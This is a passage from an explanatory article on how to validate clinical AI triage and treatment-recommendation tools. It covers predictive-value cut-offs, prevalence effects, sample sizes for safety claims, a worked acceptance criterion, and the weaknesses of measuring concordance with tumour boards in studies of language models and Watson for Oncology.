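Many clinicians would find it more natural to say how reliable an output must be before they act on it. The positive predictive value measures this for positive results, as the share that are correct, and the negative predictive value does the same for negative results. Tool A marks 505 cases for a standard plan and 500 of them are suitable, so its negative predictive value is 99.0%. For tool B, 750 of 765 are suitable, which gives 98.0%.

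In *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used these measures to build SA-ROC, a method for software that gives each patient a risk score. Clinicians first set a minimum for each predictive value, for example 95% for ruling disease in and 99% for ruling it out. A program then tries every score in a set of past cases as a possible cut-off. The rule-in cut-off is the lowest score at which the cases at or above it still meet the rule-in minimum. The rule-out cut-off is the highest score at which the cases below it still meet the rule-out minimum. Software may act on cases in these two groups. A clinician must review the cases between them, which the researchers call the Gray Zone.

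Raising either minimum widens this zone, so clinicians can see how much work their demands add. They can also fix the workload and one minimum, and let the program find the best value for the other. Or they can assign a value to each correct decision, error and referral to a human, and the program searches for the pair of cut-offs with the highest total. When the researchers used these values to make a missed cancer unacceptable, the best policy for one mammography tool was to rule out nobody.

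A predictive value is an average for a group, so a group can meet the required value and still include cases whose risk exceeds a clinician's threshold. Suppose a tool gives the lowest scores to 500 of the invented board's cases, and five of them need discussion. The group meets a 99% minimum. But errors tend to cluster near the cut-off, so four of the five might be among the group's 50 highest scores, which means 8% of those 50 cases need discussion. A clinician with a 5% threshold would want to discuss all 50, but the policy she approved sends them to a standard plan. Testers should therefore report the error rate just inside each cut-off as well as the group average.

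### 290 mammograms without a cancer

Kim and colleagues compared two FDA-cleared mammography tools, referred to here as AI 1 and AI 2 because they did not name the products. The usual measure of such a tool's performance is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case. AI 1 had an AUC of 0.928 and AI 2 had 0.882, so a buyer who compared only AUCs would choose AI 1.

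The researchers then set both minimums to 100%, allowing no missed cancers among the cases ruled out. Of 1,000 mammograms, AI 1 ruled out 167 and AI 2 ruled out 290, a difference of 123 (95% confidence interval, 87 to 150). When the researchers relaxed the minimums to below 95%, AI 1 needed less human review.

This reversal follows from how the method places the cut-off. At 100%, the rule-out group ends at the cancer with the lowest score. AI 1 must have scored one cancer so low that only about 167 healthy cases scored lower. One cancer among 400 hardly affects the AUC, but it limits the size of the rule-out group. The comparison is a good reason not to choose a screening tool by AUC alone, though at the strictest setting the size of each group depends on a single patient.

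The confidence interval cannot fully reflect this dependence, because the researchers calculated it from 2,000 random samples drawn from the same 1,000 cases. None of those samples can contain a cancer that scored lower than the lowest-scoring one in the original. The researchers acknowledge that cut-offs near 100% are based on very few cases and may be unstable.

They also report that radiologists were least accurate on the mammograms that the tools had ruled out with most confidence, because the radiologists flagged many healthy women as suspicious. The tools might help to prevent unnecessary recalls, but the program had set the cut-off so that this group contained no cancers. The only possible errors there were therefore false alarms by radiologists.

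### Forty per cent with cancer

Of the 1,000 women in the sample, 400 had cancer. In ordinary screening the figure is closer to 5 in 1,000. Researchers often add extra cancer cases because they would otherwise need a much larger sample. But predictive values change with prevalence, the share of people who have the condition.

Suppose a tool's rule-in group in this sample had a positive predictive value of 90%. If 5 in 1,000 women had cancer and the tool scored cancers and healthy cases just as before, the value would fall to about 6%. A clinic that let the software recall patients automatically because it was "90% reliable" would recall about 15 healthy women for every woman with cancer.

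A rule-out tool removes a larger share of patients from the worklist when disease is rare. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this share, which adds the healthy patients the tool clears to the diseased patients it clears by mistake. At low prevalence, the result is close to the tool's specificity, the proportion of healthy people it clears. AI 2 cleared 290 of 600 healthy women (48%), so in ordinary screening it would remove about 48% of women from the worklist, compared with 29% in the enriched sample.

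Kim and colleagues simulated prevalences from 1% to 40% by varying the number of cancers they drew from their sample. This method assumes that scores for cancers are spread the same way at every hospital, and that the same is true of scores for healthy breasts. The researchers say the simulation cannot replace testing at other hospitals. Net benefit also depends on the mix of cases. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains that researchers who include only some of the healthy patients have to weight their results to restore the true proportions.

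The same problem affects the invented board. If a specialist centre took on harder cases, so that 300 of every 1,000 needed discussion, tool A would still find 95% of them and miss the other 15. It would mark about 404 cases for a standard plan, so 3.7% of those marks would be wrong, almost four times the earlier 1.0%, even though the software had not changed.

One remedy is to set the cut-offs with recent cases from the hospital that will use the tool. Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues tried this in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, with software for detecting serious abnormalities on head CT scans. An experienced neuroradiologist's hand-designed rule had a positive predictive value of 92% on one set of scans but 70% on another from the same hospital. The researchers' method accepts a cut-off only if the upper end of the error rate's confidence interval meets the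 target. In one comparison, this reduced false positives from 233 to 8 but left 14% of scans unclassified.

The guarantee holds only if the local cases resemble future ones and have correct labels. The researchers set the cut-offs using labels from routine reports, then tested them on scans that a senior specialist had examined carefully. The negative predictive value fell short of the target, which they attribute to abnormalities that the routine reports had probably missed. If a hospital calibrates a tool using labels that omit missed diagnoses, it will set the rule-out cut-off too high.

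### How many cases without a severe error

If a test finds no missed cancers among 290 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were *r*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* cases would be (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For AI 1's 167 cases, the limit is about 1.8%.

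In ordinary screening, a 1% cancer rate among women the tool ruled out would be higher than the rate among all women before the test. The share of cancers that the tool wrongly clears is a more useful measure there. It cleared none of 400 cancers, which is consistent with a true share of up to about 0.75%.

Any tool would also have had a result of zero, because the program placed the cut-off at the lowest-scoring cancer in the same 1,000 cases. Among new patients, roughly 1 cancer in 400 would be expected to score below that cut-off. If a hospital picked AI 2 because its rule-out group was larger, it would be using the same cases a second time, and even the 1% limit would be too optimistic. The problem is worse at less strict settings. A program that searches for the highest cut-off with an observed value of 99% will tend to stop after a lucky run of cases, so the value in new patients will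 often be below 99%. The remedy is to freeze the cut-off and test it on new cases.

The rule of three gives the minimum size for that test. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts are severely wrong, the invented hospital needs about 300 drafts with no severe errors, or 15 weeks of cases. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000, which would take three years, and the manufacturer would probably have replaced the software by then. The definition of *severe* has to stay the same throughout. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99%, the smaller test would need about 460 drafts.

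A test that allows no errors is cheap but will reject many good tools. If a tool's true rate of severe errors were 0.5%, half the limit, it would still have a 78% chance of at least one error in 300 drafts. Larger tests can allow a few errors and provide the same assurance:

| Drafts tested | Severe errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
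|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% | 39% |
| 773 | 3 | 93% | 46% |

In every row, a tool with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. The larger tests don't protect patients any better, but they are fairer to the manufacturer and less likely to deprive the board of a useful tool.

A count of zero is also weaker evidence of safety if reviewers could have missed errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and in how many patients. If the reviewers of 300 drafts would recognise only half of the severe errors, finding none supports an upper limit of 2% on the severe error rate instead of 1%.

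### How much worse than today

A fixed limit does not reflect how the board performs without the tool. Medical researchers often test whether a new method is *non-inferior*, meaning not worse than the current one by more than a stated margin. The new method passes if the confidence interval for the difference excludes any loss larger than the margin. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast screening, used this design.

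The comparison is necessary when bad outcomes also occur without the new method. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the result would have supported a limit of 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected some liver problems anyway, so they added patients who received other painkillers and set the margin as a ratio of 1.05. If 5 in 1,000 comparison patients had liver problems, the rate among patients given the drug could be no higher than 5.25 in 1,000.

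Suppose 2% of the invented board's own plans are seriously wrong, and the hospital would accept 1 percentage point more in exchange for the time saved. To show with 95% confidence that the tool's effect on the error rate is within that margin, the hospital would need about 2,400 cases planned with the tool and 2,400 without. It would then have an 80% chance of showing this if the two sets of plans are equally good. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of cases needed. If the board planned the same cases both ways and half of the errors were the same, the total could fall to about 1,200 cases, although members might remember the drafts.

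Given these numbers, everyone who pays for the trial has a reason to prefer a wide margin, so the manufacturer should not choose it. A statistician should calculate how many patients each margin could harm, but should not choose the margin either. A margin of 1 point would permit up to 10 more seriously wrong plans a year on this board. As with the threshold, clinicians can explain the consequences, but patients bear the extra risk and should have at least an equal say. The hospital's clinical safety officer should record the margin and the reasons for it before the first case.

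The hospital should also measure the margin from a fixed baseline, which is the board's performance before it had the tool. If each new version were instead allowed to be 1 percentage point worse than the last, three updates could raise the error rate from 2% to 5% without any version failing its test.

### Average safety and the patients who die

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed how an overall guarantee can fail the patients who matter most. The team tested a model that used clinical data to predict whether people with non-small-cell lung cancer would die within two years. The test used the records of 123 patients, 28 of whom had died. A program turned each prediction into one of three actions: release the patient without review, flag the case as urgent, or leave it for ordinary review. The program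 aimed to include the true outcome among its predictions for 90% of patients.

The model came from a group with a higher death rate, so the researchers corrected its scores. The share of patients needing review fell from 100% to 42.5%, and the overall success rate barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But on average the program would have released 39% of the patients who died, which these figures don't show.

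Deaths made up about 23% of the group, and the program could be wrong for 10% of everyone. If all the errors fell on patients who died, the program could meet its 90% target while covering only 56% of them. The problem is worse for the invented board. Only 10% of its cases need discussion, so a tool that sent every patient to a standard plan would be right 90% of the time and miss every one of them.

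When Li and colleagues set a separate cut-off for patients who died, the program released only 1.7% of them without review, but it sent 95.6% of all patients for review. Setting a cut-off that allowed any release required at least nine deaths, and the samples used to set it contained about seven on average. The researchers conclude that there were too few deaths to support releasing patients without review. The percentages are rough because the tests used past records from a single collection and repeatedly divided the same 123 patients. The method of division is still worth copying, with one group used to correct the scores, one to set the cut-offs and one to count the errors.

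The same reasoning applies to types of patient. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) notes that a guarantee can hold on average but fail for an identifiable subgroup. In a Swedish collection of mammograms, Mastrianni and colleagues found that the software's AUC fell from 0.953 for the least dense breasts to 0.859 for the densest, and the share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 82% to 52%. Yet they calculated that using the software to rule out half of the healthy women would miss almost no additional cancers in any density group, because the software tended to miss cancers that the radiologists missed too. The harm added by a rule-out tool depends on how many of the cases it misses would have been caught by a human, which cannot be measured by testing the software alone. The calculation assumed that radiologists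 would judge the remaining scans as before, which the researchers consider unlikely.

Statistical methods can't make up for having too few patients with a rare cancer. If 10 of the invented board's 1,000 patients a year have an unusual tumour type, it would need 30 years to collect 300 cases. Thirty similar hospitals could do it in one year if they pooled their cases and agreed on what counts as a severe error. Developers can also write artificial cases, which would show whether the tool applies the right guideline but not how often it fails on real records. Until there is enough evidence, the safest course is to send these patients to full discussion whatever the tool recommends. The ten extra discussions would take the board a total of 45 minutes a year.

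Testing many small groups also raises the chance that a tool passes by luck. Suppose a hospital tests a tool in ten groups and approves it for whichever groups pass. If the tool's error rate is exactly at the limit in every group, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. The hospital should name the groups in advance and keep the list short.

### An acceptance criterion written out

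Suppose the invented board's clinicians and patients look at the consequences together and settle on a threshold of 3%, or about 32 needless discussions for each needed one. At 3%, tool A has a net benefit of 0.083 and tool B has 0.080, so the hospital decides to test tool A, which also drafts recommendations. Its acceptance criterion, with invented figures throughout, could read:

1. This criterion covers one numbered version of tool A, with fixed cut-offs, for adults newly diagnosed with lung cancer at this hospital. A new version needs a new test.
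2. The test uses 773 consecutive new cases. The hospital will not count any case that it or the manufacturer used to choose or adjust the tool. The board will discuss every case in full without seeing the tool's output.
3. Three specialists will judge each draft independently. A draft is severely wrong if at least two of them conclude that following it could cause death, lasting organ damage or the loss of a chance of cure. This includes harm from a missing test or treatment.
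4. The tool fails if more than three drafts are severely wrong. Three or fewer support 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.
5. The same specialists will decide which cases needed a full discussion. The hospital must be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the cases marked for a standard plan did. If the tool marks 400 cases for a standard plan, no more than six may have needed discussion. The hospital will report the 50 cases nearest the cut-off separately.
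6. Patients over 80, patients with poor kidney function and patients with rare tumour types will have a full discussion whatever the tool recommends. The hospital may lift this rule for one of these groups after at least 100 of its cases marked for a standard plan have included none that needed discussion.
7. If the tool produces no draft, the case stays in the test and goes to full discussion. The tool fails if this happens in more than 5% of cases.
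8. Each version gets one attempt. The hospital will not extend a failed test or remove cases from it.
9. The clinical safety officer will sign this criterion before the first case. The hospital will publish it with the thresholds that clinicians and patients first proposed, the reasons for choosing 3%, and the result, whether the tool passes or fails.

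## Using tumour board decisions to judge the system

The invented hospital's acceptance criterion requires three specialists to judge each of 773 drafts. Most researchers who test these systems use a method that takes less work, because hospitals already have thousands of tumour board decisions on file. The researchers give the system the information the board had and measure its concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation matches the board's. This makes the board's decision the reference standard, the answer treated as correct. But concordance measures safety only if the board's decisions were right, and hospitals rarely check that.

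### Information that the record leaves out

Board members often know things about a patient that the software never receives. A surgeon may have noticed that she was breathless after walking from the waiting room. A nurse may know that she looks after a husband with dementia and won't stay in hospital overnight. An earlier drug may have left her with numb hands, and the nearest radiotherapy machine may be two hours away. A plan that departs from the guideline for one of these reasons could be the best one for her, but it would count as wrong under a reference standard that left those reasons out.

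Webb, Thavanesan and colleagues surveyed 60 members of oesophageal cancer teams in the UK and Ireland in late 2023 about what they weigh when choosing a treatment (*Health care professionals’ perceptions of machine learning based clinical decision support systems*). Respondents picked from a list of 18 factors and added others, including poor hearing, which some treatments make worse; a job or hobby that nerve damage would threaten; and the impression a patient gives from the end of the bed. Patient preference was important to 88% of respondents, but only 69% said their meetings routinely discussed it. Teams often hold the first discussion before anyone has recorded what the patient wants. *The initiation of the second-step intradisciplinary tumor board discussion* (Mangel, Kövér and colleagues, 2025) describes a Hungarian cancer centre that added a second meeting, partly to fit decisions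 to what patients preferred and could tolerate.

The British survey also compared clinicians' priorities with a model that the same research group trained on treatment decisions for 893 patients in Southampton. General fitness and spread to distant organs came top in both rankings. Age came third in the model but ninth for the clinicians, and British guidelines do not use age to direct treatment. Doctors may use age as a rough measure of fitness, or they may undertreat older people without meaning to. If they do undertreat them, a tool that copied this habit would match the board's decisions more often than a tool that ignored age.

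By contrast, more than 97% of respondents considered heart failure and dementia important, but the model gave them almost no weight, probably because few of the Southampton patients had either condition. Only about 6% to 8% of the clinicians invited took part, so the percentages may not hold for these teams in general.

Discussion also changes plans. *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons' Initial Recommendations* covers 216 patients at one hospital. The board added to the surgeon's original plan in 38.4% of cases and replaced it in 25.0%, but switched between curative and palliative treatment for only five patients. The same tool could therefore score very differently depending on whether it is compared with the surgeon's plan or the board's, though these figures don't show that the board's plans were better.

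### The same patient at different boards

Reliable boards would usually reach the same decision about the same patient. In Denmark, the lung cancer boards of four university hospitals assessed 60 fictitious cases and disagreed about 16. *Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions can be reduced* (Gouliaev, Szejniuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a meeting in October 2024 where 52 specialists, in five regional teams, reconsidered 15 of the hardest cases. The teams watched the same experts present the same scans and submitted their answers before a general discussion. All five agreed on the stage, the aim and the treatment in only three cases.

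The teams disagreed about the stage of two patients who had a little fluid around a lung that nobody had tested for cancer cells. Some teams chose stage IIIA, where a cure may be possible, and others chose stage IVA, where it usually isn't. In three cases, the teams could not agree whether to aim for a cure because the presentation left out the patient's performance status, a standard score of how active a person can be. Some hospitals could also offer immunotherapy with chemotherapy before surgery, while others had not yet introduced it. In many of these cases, any recommendation from a tool would match some Danish boards and contradict others.

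*The sarcoma ring trial* put five common cases of soft tissue sarcoma to 21 German-speaking centres. Agreement between centres was low, although specialists within each centre agreed closely. A hospital that tested a tool only against its own board could mistake that agreement for correctness. The paper cites a British study in which 12 centres assessed 21 patients with sarcomas at the back of the abdomen. For 11 of them, some centres recommended curative surgery and others recommended palliative treatment.

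Boards differ most over borderline patients. *Lung Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making Challenges in Perioperative NSCLC*, a review of decisions about the most common type of lung cancer, reports the largest differences for patients whose cancer may have reached lymph nodes in the middle of the chest and whose surgeons cannot be sure of removing it all. The hypothetical board would also most want a reliable second opinion on these patients.

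A board can also disagree with its own earlier decisions. At the Danish meeting, the teams agreed on the broad stage (I–II, III or IV) in 12 of the 15 cases, up from 3 of the same 15 in the earlier study. Specialists from one or more regions must therefore have changed their answer in at least nine cases. Joint presentation of the scans probably explains much of the change, so the comparison doesn't test consistency alone. A better test would give one board the same cases twice, some months apart, without reminding members of their first answers.

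Patients do not always receive the treatment the board recommended. *Using Brain Tumor MRI Structured Reporting to Quantify the Impact of Imaging* reports that doctors carried out 155 of a brain tumour board's 184 recommendations (84.2%). Treatment differed from the recommendation for 26 patients, 12 of whom started a new chemotherapy in clinic. *Impact of GI Tumor Board on Patient Management and Adherence to Guidelines* cites a study in which doctors fully implemented 72% of recommendations. Some of the other patients in that study were too unwell for the recommended treatment. Webb and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of treatment decisions depart from clinicians' recommendations because of patient preference.

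In many of these cases the board's recommendation was probably not the best available answer by the time treatment began. A researcher could instead use the treatment actually given as the reference, but then changes caused by a drug shortage or a missed appointment would be counted as correct treatment decisions.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Concordance would be hard to interpret even if boards were always right. Suppose a tool and a tumour board each recommend surgery for 85 of 100 patients. They agree on surgery for 80 patients and on another treatment for 10, so their concordance is 90%. A program that recommended surgery for everyone, without using any patient records, would reach 85% concordance with the board.

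Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The first step is to work out how often the two would agree if each assigned its recommendations at random in the same proportions, which is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. The second is to divide the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The program that always recommended surgery would score 0. The tool's 0.61 is a fairer summary than 90% because the board chose something other than surgery for 15 patients, and the tool disagreed with the board on five of them.

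Published kappas need careful reading because some may not be corrected for chance agreement. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) argue in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* that when there are many possible treatments, chance matches are so rare that kappa is effectively the same as percentage agreement. Their kappas are the percentages written as decimals, so they are not comparable with another study's corrected figures. Liu, Wang and He (2026), in the systematic review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, cite a study with a concordance of 76.4% and a kappa of 0.764. Both figures can be right only if chance agreement was impossible.

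A low kappa can also be misleading. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026) asked two oncologists to score the board's and ChatGPT-5's recommendations for 242 patients with gynaecological cancers. Both sets of recommendations scored well, but the kappas for agreement between board and model were only 0.26 and 0.33. One oncologist gave the board an average of 93.8% of the maximum score and the model 89.4%.

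The paper interprets these kappas as only fair agreement on treatment. But it gives a separate kappa for each oncologist, which suggests that the calculation compared scores, not treatments. In that case, two quite different operations would count as agreement if both received a 5. When most scores are 4 or 5, a lot of agreement is also expected by chance, and subtracting it lowers kappa.

### A perfect system that scores 90%

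Correcting agreement scores for chance does not remove the effect of the board's own errors. Suppose each case has two options, one of them right, and the board picks the right one 90% of the time. A system that was always right would agree with the board in only 90% of cases, and researchers would mark it wrong in the other 10%, where it could have helped most. A system that matched every board decision, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

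An imperfect reference also leaves a system's accuracy uncertain. If a system agrees with this board in 82% of cases, its accuracy could be anywhere from 72% (if it repeated all of the board's mistakes) to 92% (if it was right every time the board was wrong).

Strict limits on severe errors are the hardest to check when the board itself makes mistakes. The hypothetical hospital allows three severely wrong drafts in 773. If it scored the drafts against a board that was wrong in 10% of cases, a perfect tool would appear to make about 77 errors. Few of them might look severe, but specialists would have to read them all to find out.

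### Recent comparisons with language models

Liu and colleagues reviewed 29 papers published since 2020 and concluded that AI systems agree with ordinary tumour boards in 62% to 76% of cases. The evidence for this range is limited, because their table gives an overall percentage for only four studies, each with between 25 and 179 patients. Several of the 29 papers are themselves reviews, which the review's stated criteria exclude.

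In one of the four studies, agreement depended on how the question was asked. For 179 patients with stage II colon cancer, ChatGPT-5 and the board agreed in 70.4% of cases when the options were observation, one type of chemotherapy or a stronger combination. They agreed in 91.1% when the researchers asked only whether the patient should have any further treatment. The model tended to recommend more treatment than the board did. Agreement was lower for patients who were aged 70 or over or less fit, for whom the board's knowledge of the person matters most.

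In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran two small language models on an ordinary laptop for 17 patients at a German hospital. Gemma-3-12b matched the board on whether to aim for a cure in 16 cases (94%). Gpt-oss-20b matched it in 10 (59%), and for the other seven it suggested more tests without making a clear recommendation. But the board aimed for a cure in 15 of the 17 cases, so a program that always answered "curative" would have matched it in 88% of cases. On the choice of treatment, Gemma's first choice matched the board's for six patients and gpt-oss's for seven.

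Board members also recorded whether each output contained anything potentially hazardous. They said yes in 27% of their ratings of Gemma and 17% of their ratings of gpt-oss, even though Gemma agreed with the board more often about the aim of treatment.

The board made its 17 recommendations before it saw either output, as the ethics committee required. It then changed one of them because Gemma's output included a scan finding that nobody had followed up. Measuring agreement with the original recommendations does not count this change as a benefit.

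Krollmann and colleagues scored both the tumour board and the model against the same German guideline, rather than using the board as the only reference. The study covered 30 patients who had undergone surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer. The team gave GPT-5.4 the guideline documents, ran it three times per case and took the majority answer. The model and the board each fully matched the guideline in 21 cases, but only 17 of these were the same cases. Judged against the board alone, the model would have been marked down in the four cases where it followed the guideline and the board did not. The guideline is not always right either, since the board may have departed from it because a patient was frail. With so few cases, the model's 70% match rate is compatible with a true rate of about 51% to 85%.

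Another weakness of language models is that their answers can change when researchers repeat a question, which a single concordance figure doesn't show. Asoglu and colleagues entered each case three times on the same day, and ChatGPT-5's core recommendation stayed the same in only 90 of 242 cases (37.2%). If a study runs each case only once, repeating it could give a different concordance figure.

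ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* covers a blinded comparison in Hyderabad, where GPT-4 or GPT-5 and the board assessed the same 106 patients. Agreement was moderate to high, but the patients had tumours at 21 sites, about five patients per site, so the result is weak evidence about any one cancer.

The strongest recent evidence of agreement concerns blood cancers. Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, tested HemaGuide, a system they built in Heidelberg. It sorts cases into three types and, depending on the type, uses guideline flowcharts, similar patients from more than 2,000 earlier board discussions, or an analysis of genetic findings. It agreed with the board in 81.8% of 555 cases from a hospital in Munich. The team then ran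 it for a month on Heidelberg's cases the day before each meeting, without showing the board its output, and it agreed in 82.8% of 64 cases. Similar results from two boards make it unlikely that the system was merely reproducing Heidelberg's habits, although both are German university hospitals that can offer much the same treatments.

HemaGuide's 82% is still hard to translate into a level of safety. Two haematologists scored each draft out of 10, with four points for the drugs, two for the aim of treatment and four for dosing and the patient's risks. They counted 8 or more as agreement, so a draft could in principle lose both points for the aim of treatment and still pass. The month-long trial also left out 28 of its 92 cases, and a hospital using the software every week would still have to deal with patients like these.

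Across all the tests, about half of the disagreements involved a different drug combination that guidelines also allow. The paper reasonably treats these as variation between hospitals. But in the month-long trial, only 4 of the 11 disagreements were of this kind. For the other 7, a hospital would need to know how badly each patient could have been harmed.

Two further studies did not measure concordance. In *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline-based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026) followed 728 newly diagnosed patients at four regional cancer hospitals. They tested their own system, which sends the patient's data and an American guideline to an outside language model. They counted how often doctors changed the diagnosis or treatment plan within six months. This happened to 28.1% of patients when the board had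 decided alone, 24.3% when the system had decided alone and 14.7% when both had been used. In a fourth group, 37 doctors from general and rural hospitals used the system without a board and answered questionnaires about it.

The software may not have caused the large drop to 14.7%. The paper's description of its design does not mention random allocation, and the board discussed a case again whenever it disagreed with the system, so these patients also got more of the specialists' attention. The patients were aged 20 to 60 and had no other serious illness, so the study would have excluded the 67-year-old woman with a cough and many others on a lung cancer list. A plan may also change because a tumour stops responding to a drug, rather than because the plan was wrong, and a wrong plan that nobody notices counts as a success. Some of the study's figures also do not add up. Preparation and decision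 times of 26.9 and 4.9 minutes should total 31.8, but the paper gives 29.2.

In *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning*, Spiess, Zitu and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to rate plans from a system called OncoBrain, but did not compare the plans with a tumour board's decisions. The clinicians completed 173 reviews, using cases that GPT models had drafted and clinicians had edited. On a five-point scale for the absence of safety concerns, subspecialists gave an average score of 4.80, other physicians 4.40, and advanced practice providers, such as specialist nurses, 4.60. At least one physician gave the lowest score of 1, and the averages don't show how many plans were dangerous. Only one subspecialist rated each plan, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. OncoBrain also prompted clinicians for missing details before it drafted a plan, and a hospital's records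 would not always contain those details.

The people who judged the outputs, and what they knew, varied a good deal:

| Study | Who judged | What the judges knew | Link to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhr and colleagues | Members of the same board | That the output came from AI, and their own earlier decision | Models made by others |
| Asoglu and colleagues | Two oncologists, both co-authors | Not which plan was the board's | Model made by others |
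| Krollmann and colleagues | One surgical oncologist | Not the board's decision, when scoring against the guideline | Model made by others, set up by the researchers |
| Zoller and colleagues | Blood cancer specialists who had not helped develop the system | Not which model produced the output, in a separate test on 45 cases | Built by the researchers |
| Ivashchuk and Hovornyan | Nobody scored the plans; the study counted later changes | The board saw the system's answer in the combined group | Built by the researchers |
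| Spiess and colleagues | 27 clinicians | That OncoBrain wrote the plan | Four authors affiliated with Oncobrain, Inc. |

Developers often have to run the first tests because nobody else can, and their involvement doesn't make a result wrong. But none of the six studies had outside experts review the board's plan and the system's plan without knowing which was which.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology had already shown how little can be learned from a concordance figure. IBM trained the system largely on cases devised by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering and the treatments those doctors preferred. A concordance study at another hospital therefore measured how far its doctors shared the preferences of doctors at one well-funded New York hospital.

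The most favourable well-known result came from Bangalore. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar and colleagues, 2018) reported 93% concordance for 638 patients. A case counted as a match if Watson had listed the board's treatment as either "recommended" or "for consideration". Agreement with the board's original decisions had been only 73%. The board then reconsidered the cases where its decision had differed from Watson's, without seeing Watson's answers. It did so because treatments and guidelines had changed since its first decisions, which was a sensible reason. But it did not reconsider the cases where they had agreed, so the review could only raise the score.

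Results elsewhere varied by cancer and country. *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China* (Zhou et al., 2019) reported concordance of 96% for ovarian cancer and 12% for stomach cancer. Chinese doctors often treat stomach cancer with S-1, a drug that American regulators have not approved. A low figure could mean that Watson was wrong, that it was unsuited to Chinese practice, or that local doctors were wrong, and concordance alone does not show which.

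In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments*. In one example, Watson recommended a treatment that included bevacizumab, which can cause serious bleeding, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a test and not a real patient. A concordance rate would count that recommendation as one disagreement, just as it would if Watson and the tumour board had chosen different but equally good drugs.

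### Judging both plans without knowing their source

A better design tests the board's plan alongside the tool's. Specialists from other hospitals receive the patient's record and both plans in random order. Someone first rewrites the plans in the same format, because a language model's long answer would otherwise reveal its source. The specialists decide whether each plan is acceptable and whether following it could cause serious harm. This counts the board's errors as well as the tool's, and the hospital needs both counts to know whether the tool is worse than current care. Zoller and colleagues recommend using independent outside experts in future tests of systems like theirs.

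At five minutes per plan, three specialists would spend a total of about 386 hours judging both plans for the invented hospital's 773 cases. If the tool and the board differed in 18% of cases, judging only those 139 would take about 70 hours. But the specialists would then miss every error that the tool and the board shared, such as a drug that both left out because they relied on last year's guideline. Adding a random 100 of the cases in which the two agreed would take another 25 hours and let the specialists estimate how common such errors are.

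Outside experts can judge a plan only from what is in the record. If the board ruled out surgery because the patient was breathless and nobody wrote that down, the experts may decide that the board's plan was too cautious. The board could record its main reason for each case in one line. The experts would score the board's plan and the system's, then read the reason and score both again. The change in scores would show how much the missing information mattered.

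Many cases have more than one good answer, so a panel could list every acceptable plan before anyone sees the tool's output. That way, researchers wouldn't mark a tool wrong for choosing a different but equally good treatment. For the three Danish cases without a performance status, the right answer might be to find out the patient's status before deciding.

Such lists can take many hours of work to agree on. The Danish meeting used three 90-minute sessions for its 15 cases, or about 16 hours of specialists' time per case, and the teams still did not fully agree on 12 of them. A panel of three would need much less time but would be more likely to leave out a reasonable option, and any list needs updating when guidelines change. The hospital should also score only the tool's first choice. Buhr and colleagues found the board's full first-line treatment somewhere in Gemma's answers for 10 of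 17 patients, but as its first choice for only six.

Specialists can also rate how much harm each disagreement could cause, on a scale like the one Wu and colleagues used for medical advice. Two tools could each agree with the invented board in 82% of cases. In the other 18%, one might mostly propose different but acceptable drugs, while the other recommends cisplatin for patients with failing kidneys. Harm ratings add a few minutes to each case, but they would distinguish the two tools. Raters should not know which plan came from the tool, since knowing can affect how harshly they judge it.

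Patient outcomes are the most convincing reference, but they take the longest to collect. Past records can't supply them directly, because nobody knows how a patient would have fared on a plan she did not receive. A hospital would have to assign patients at random to planning with or without the tool and follow them for years. If 60% of the invented board's patients survive for two years, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 57% would need about 4,200 patients in each group. Recruiting both groups would take this board more than eight years. Thirty hospitals could do it in under four months, but they would still have to wait two years for the results. Tracking severe side effects and emergency admissions would give earlier answers, but a tool that undertreats patients could look safe on those measures.

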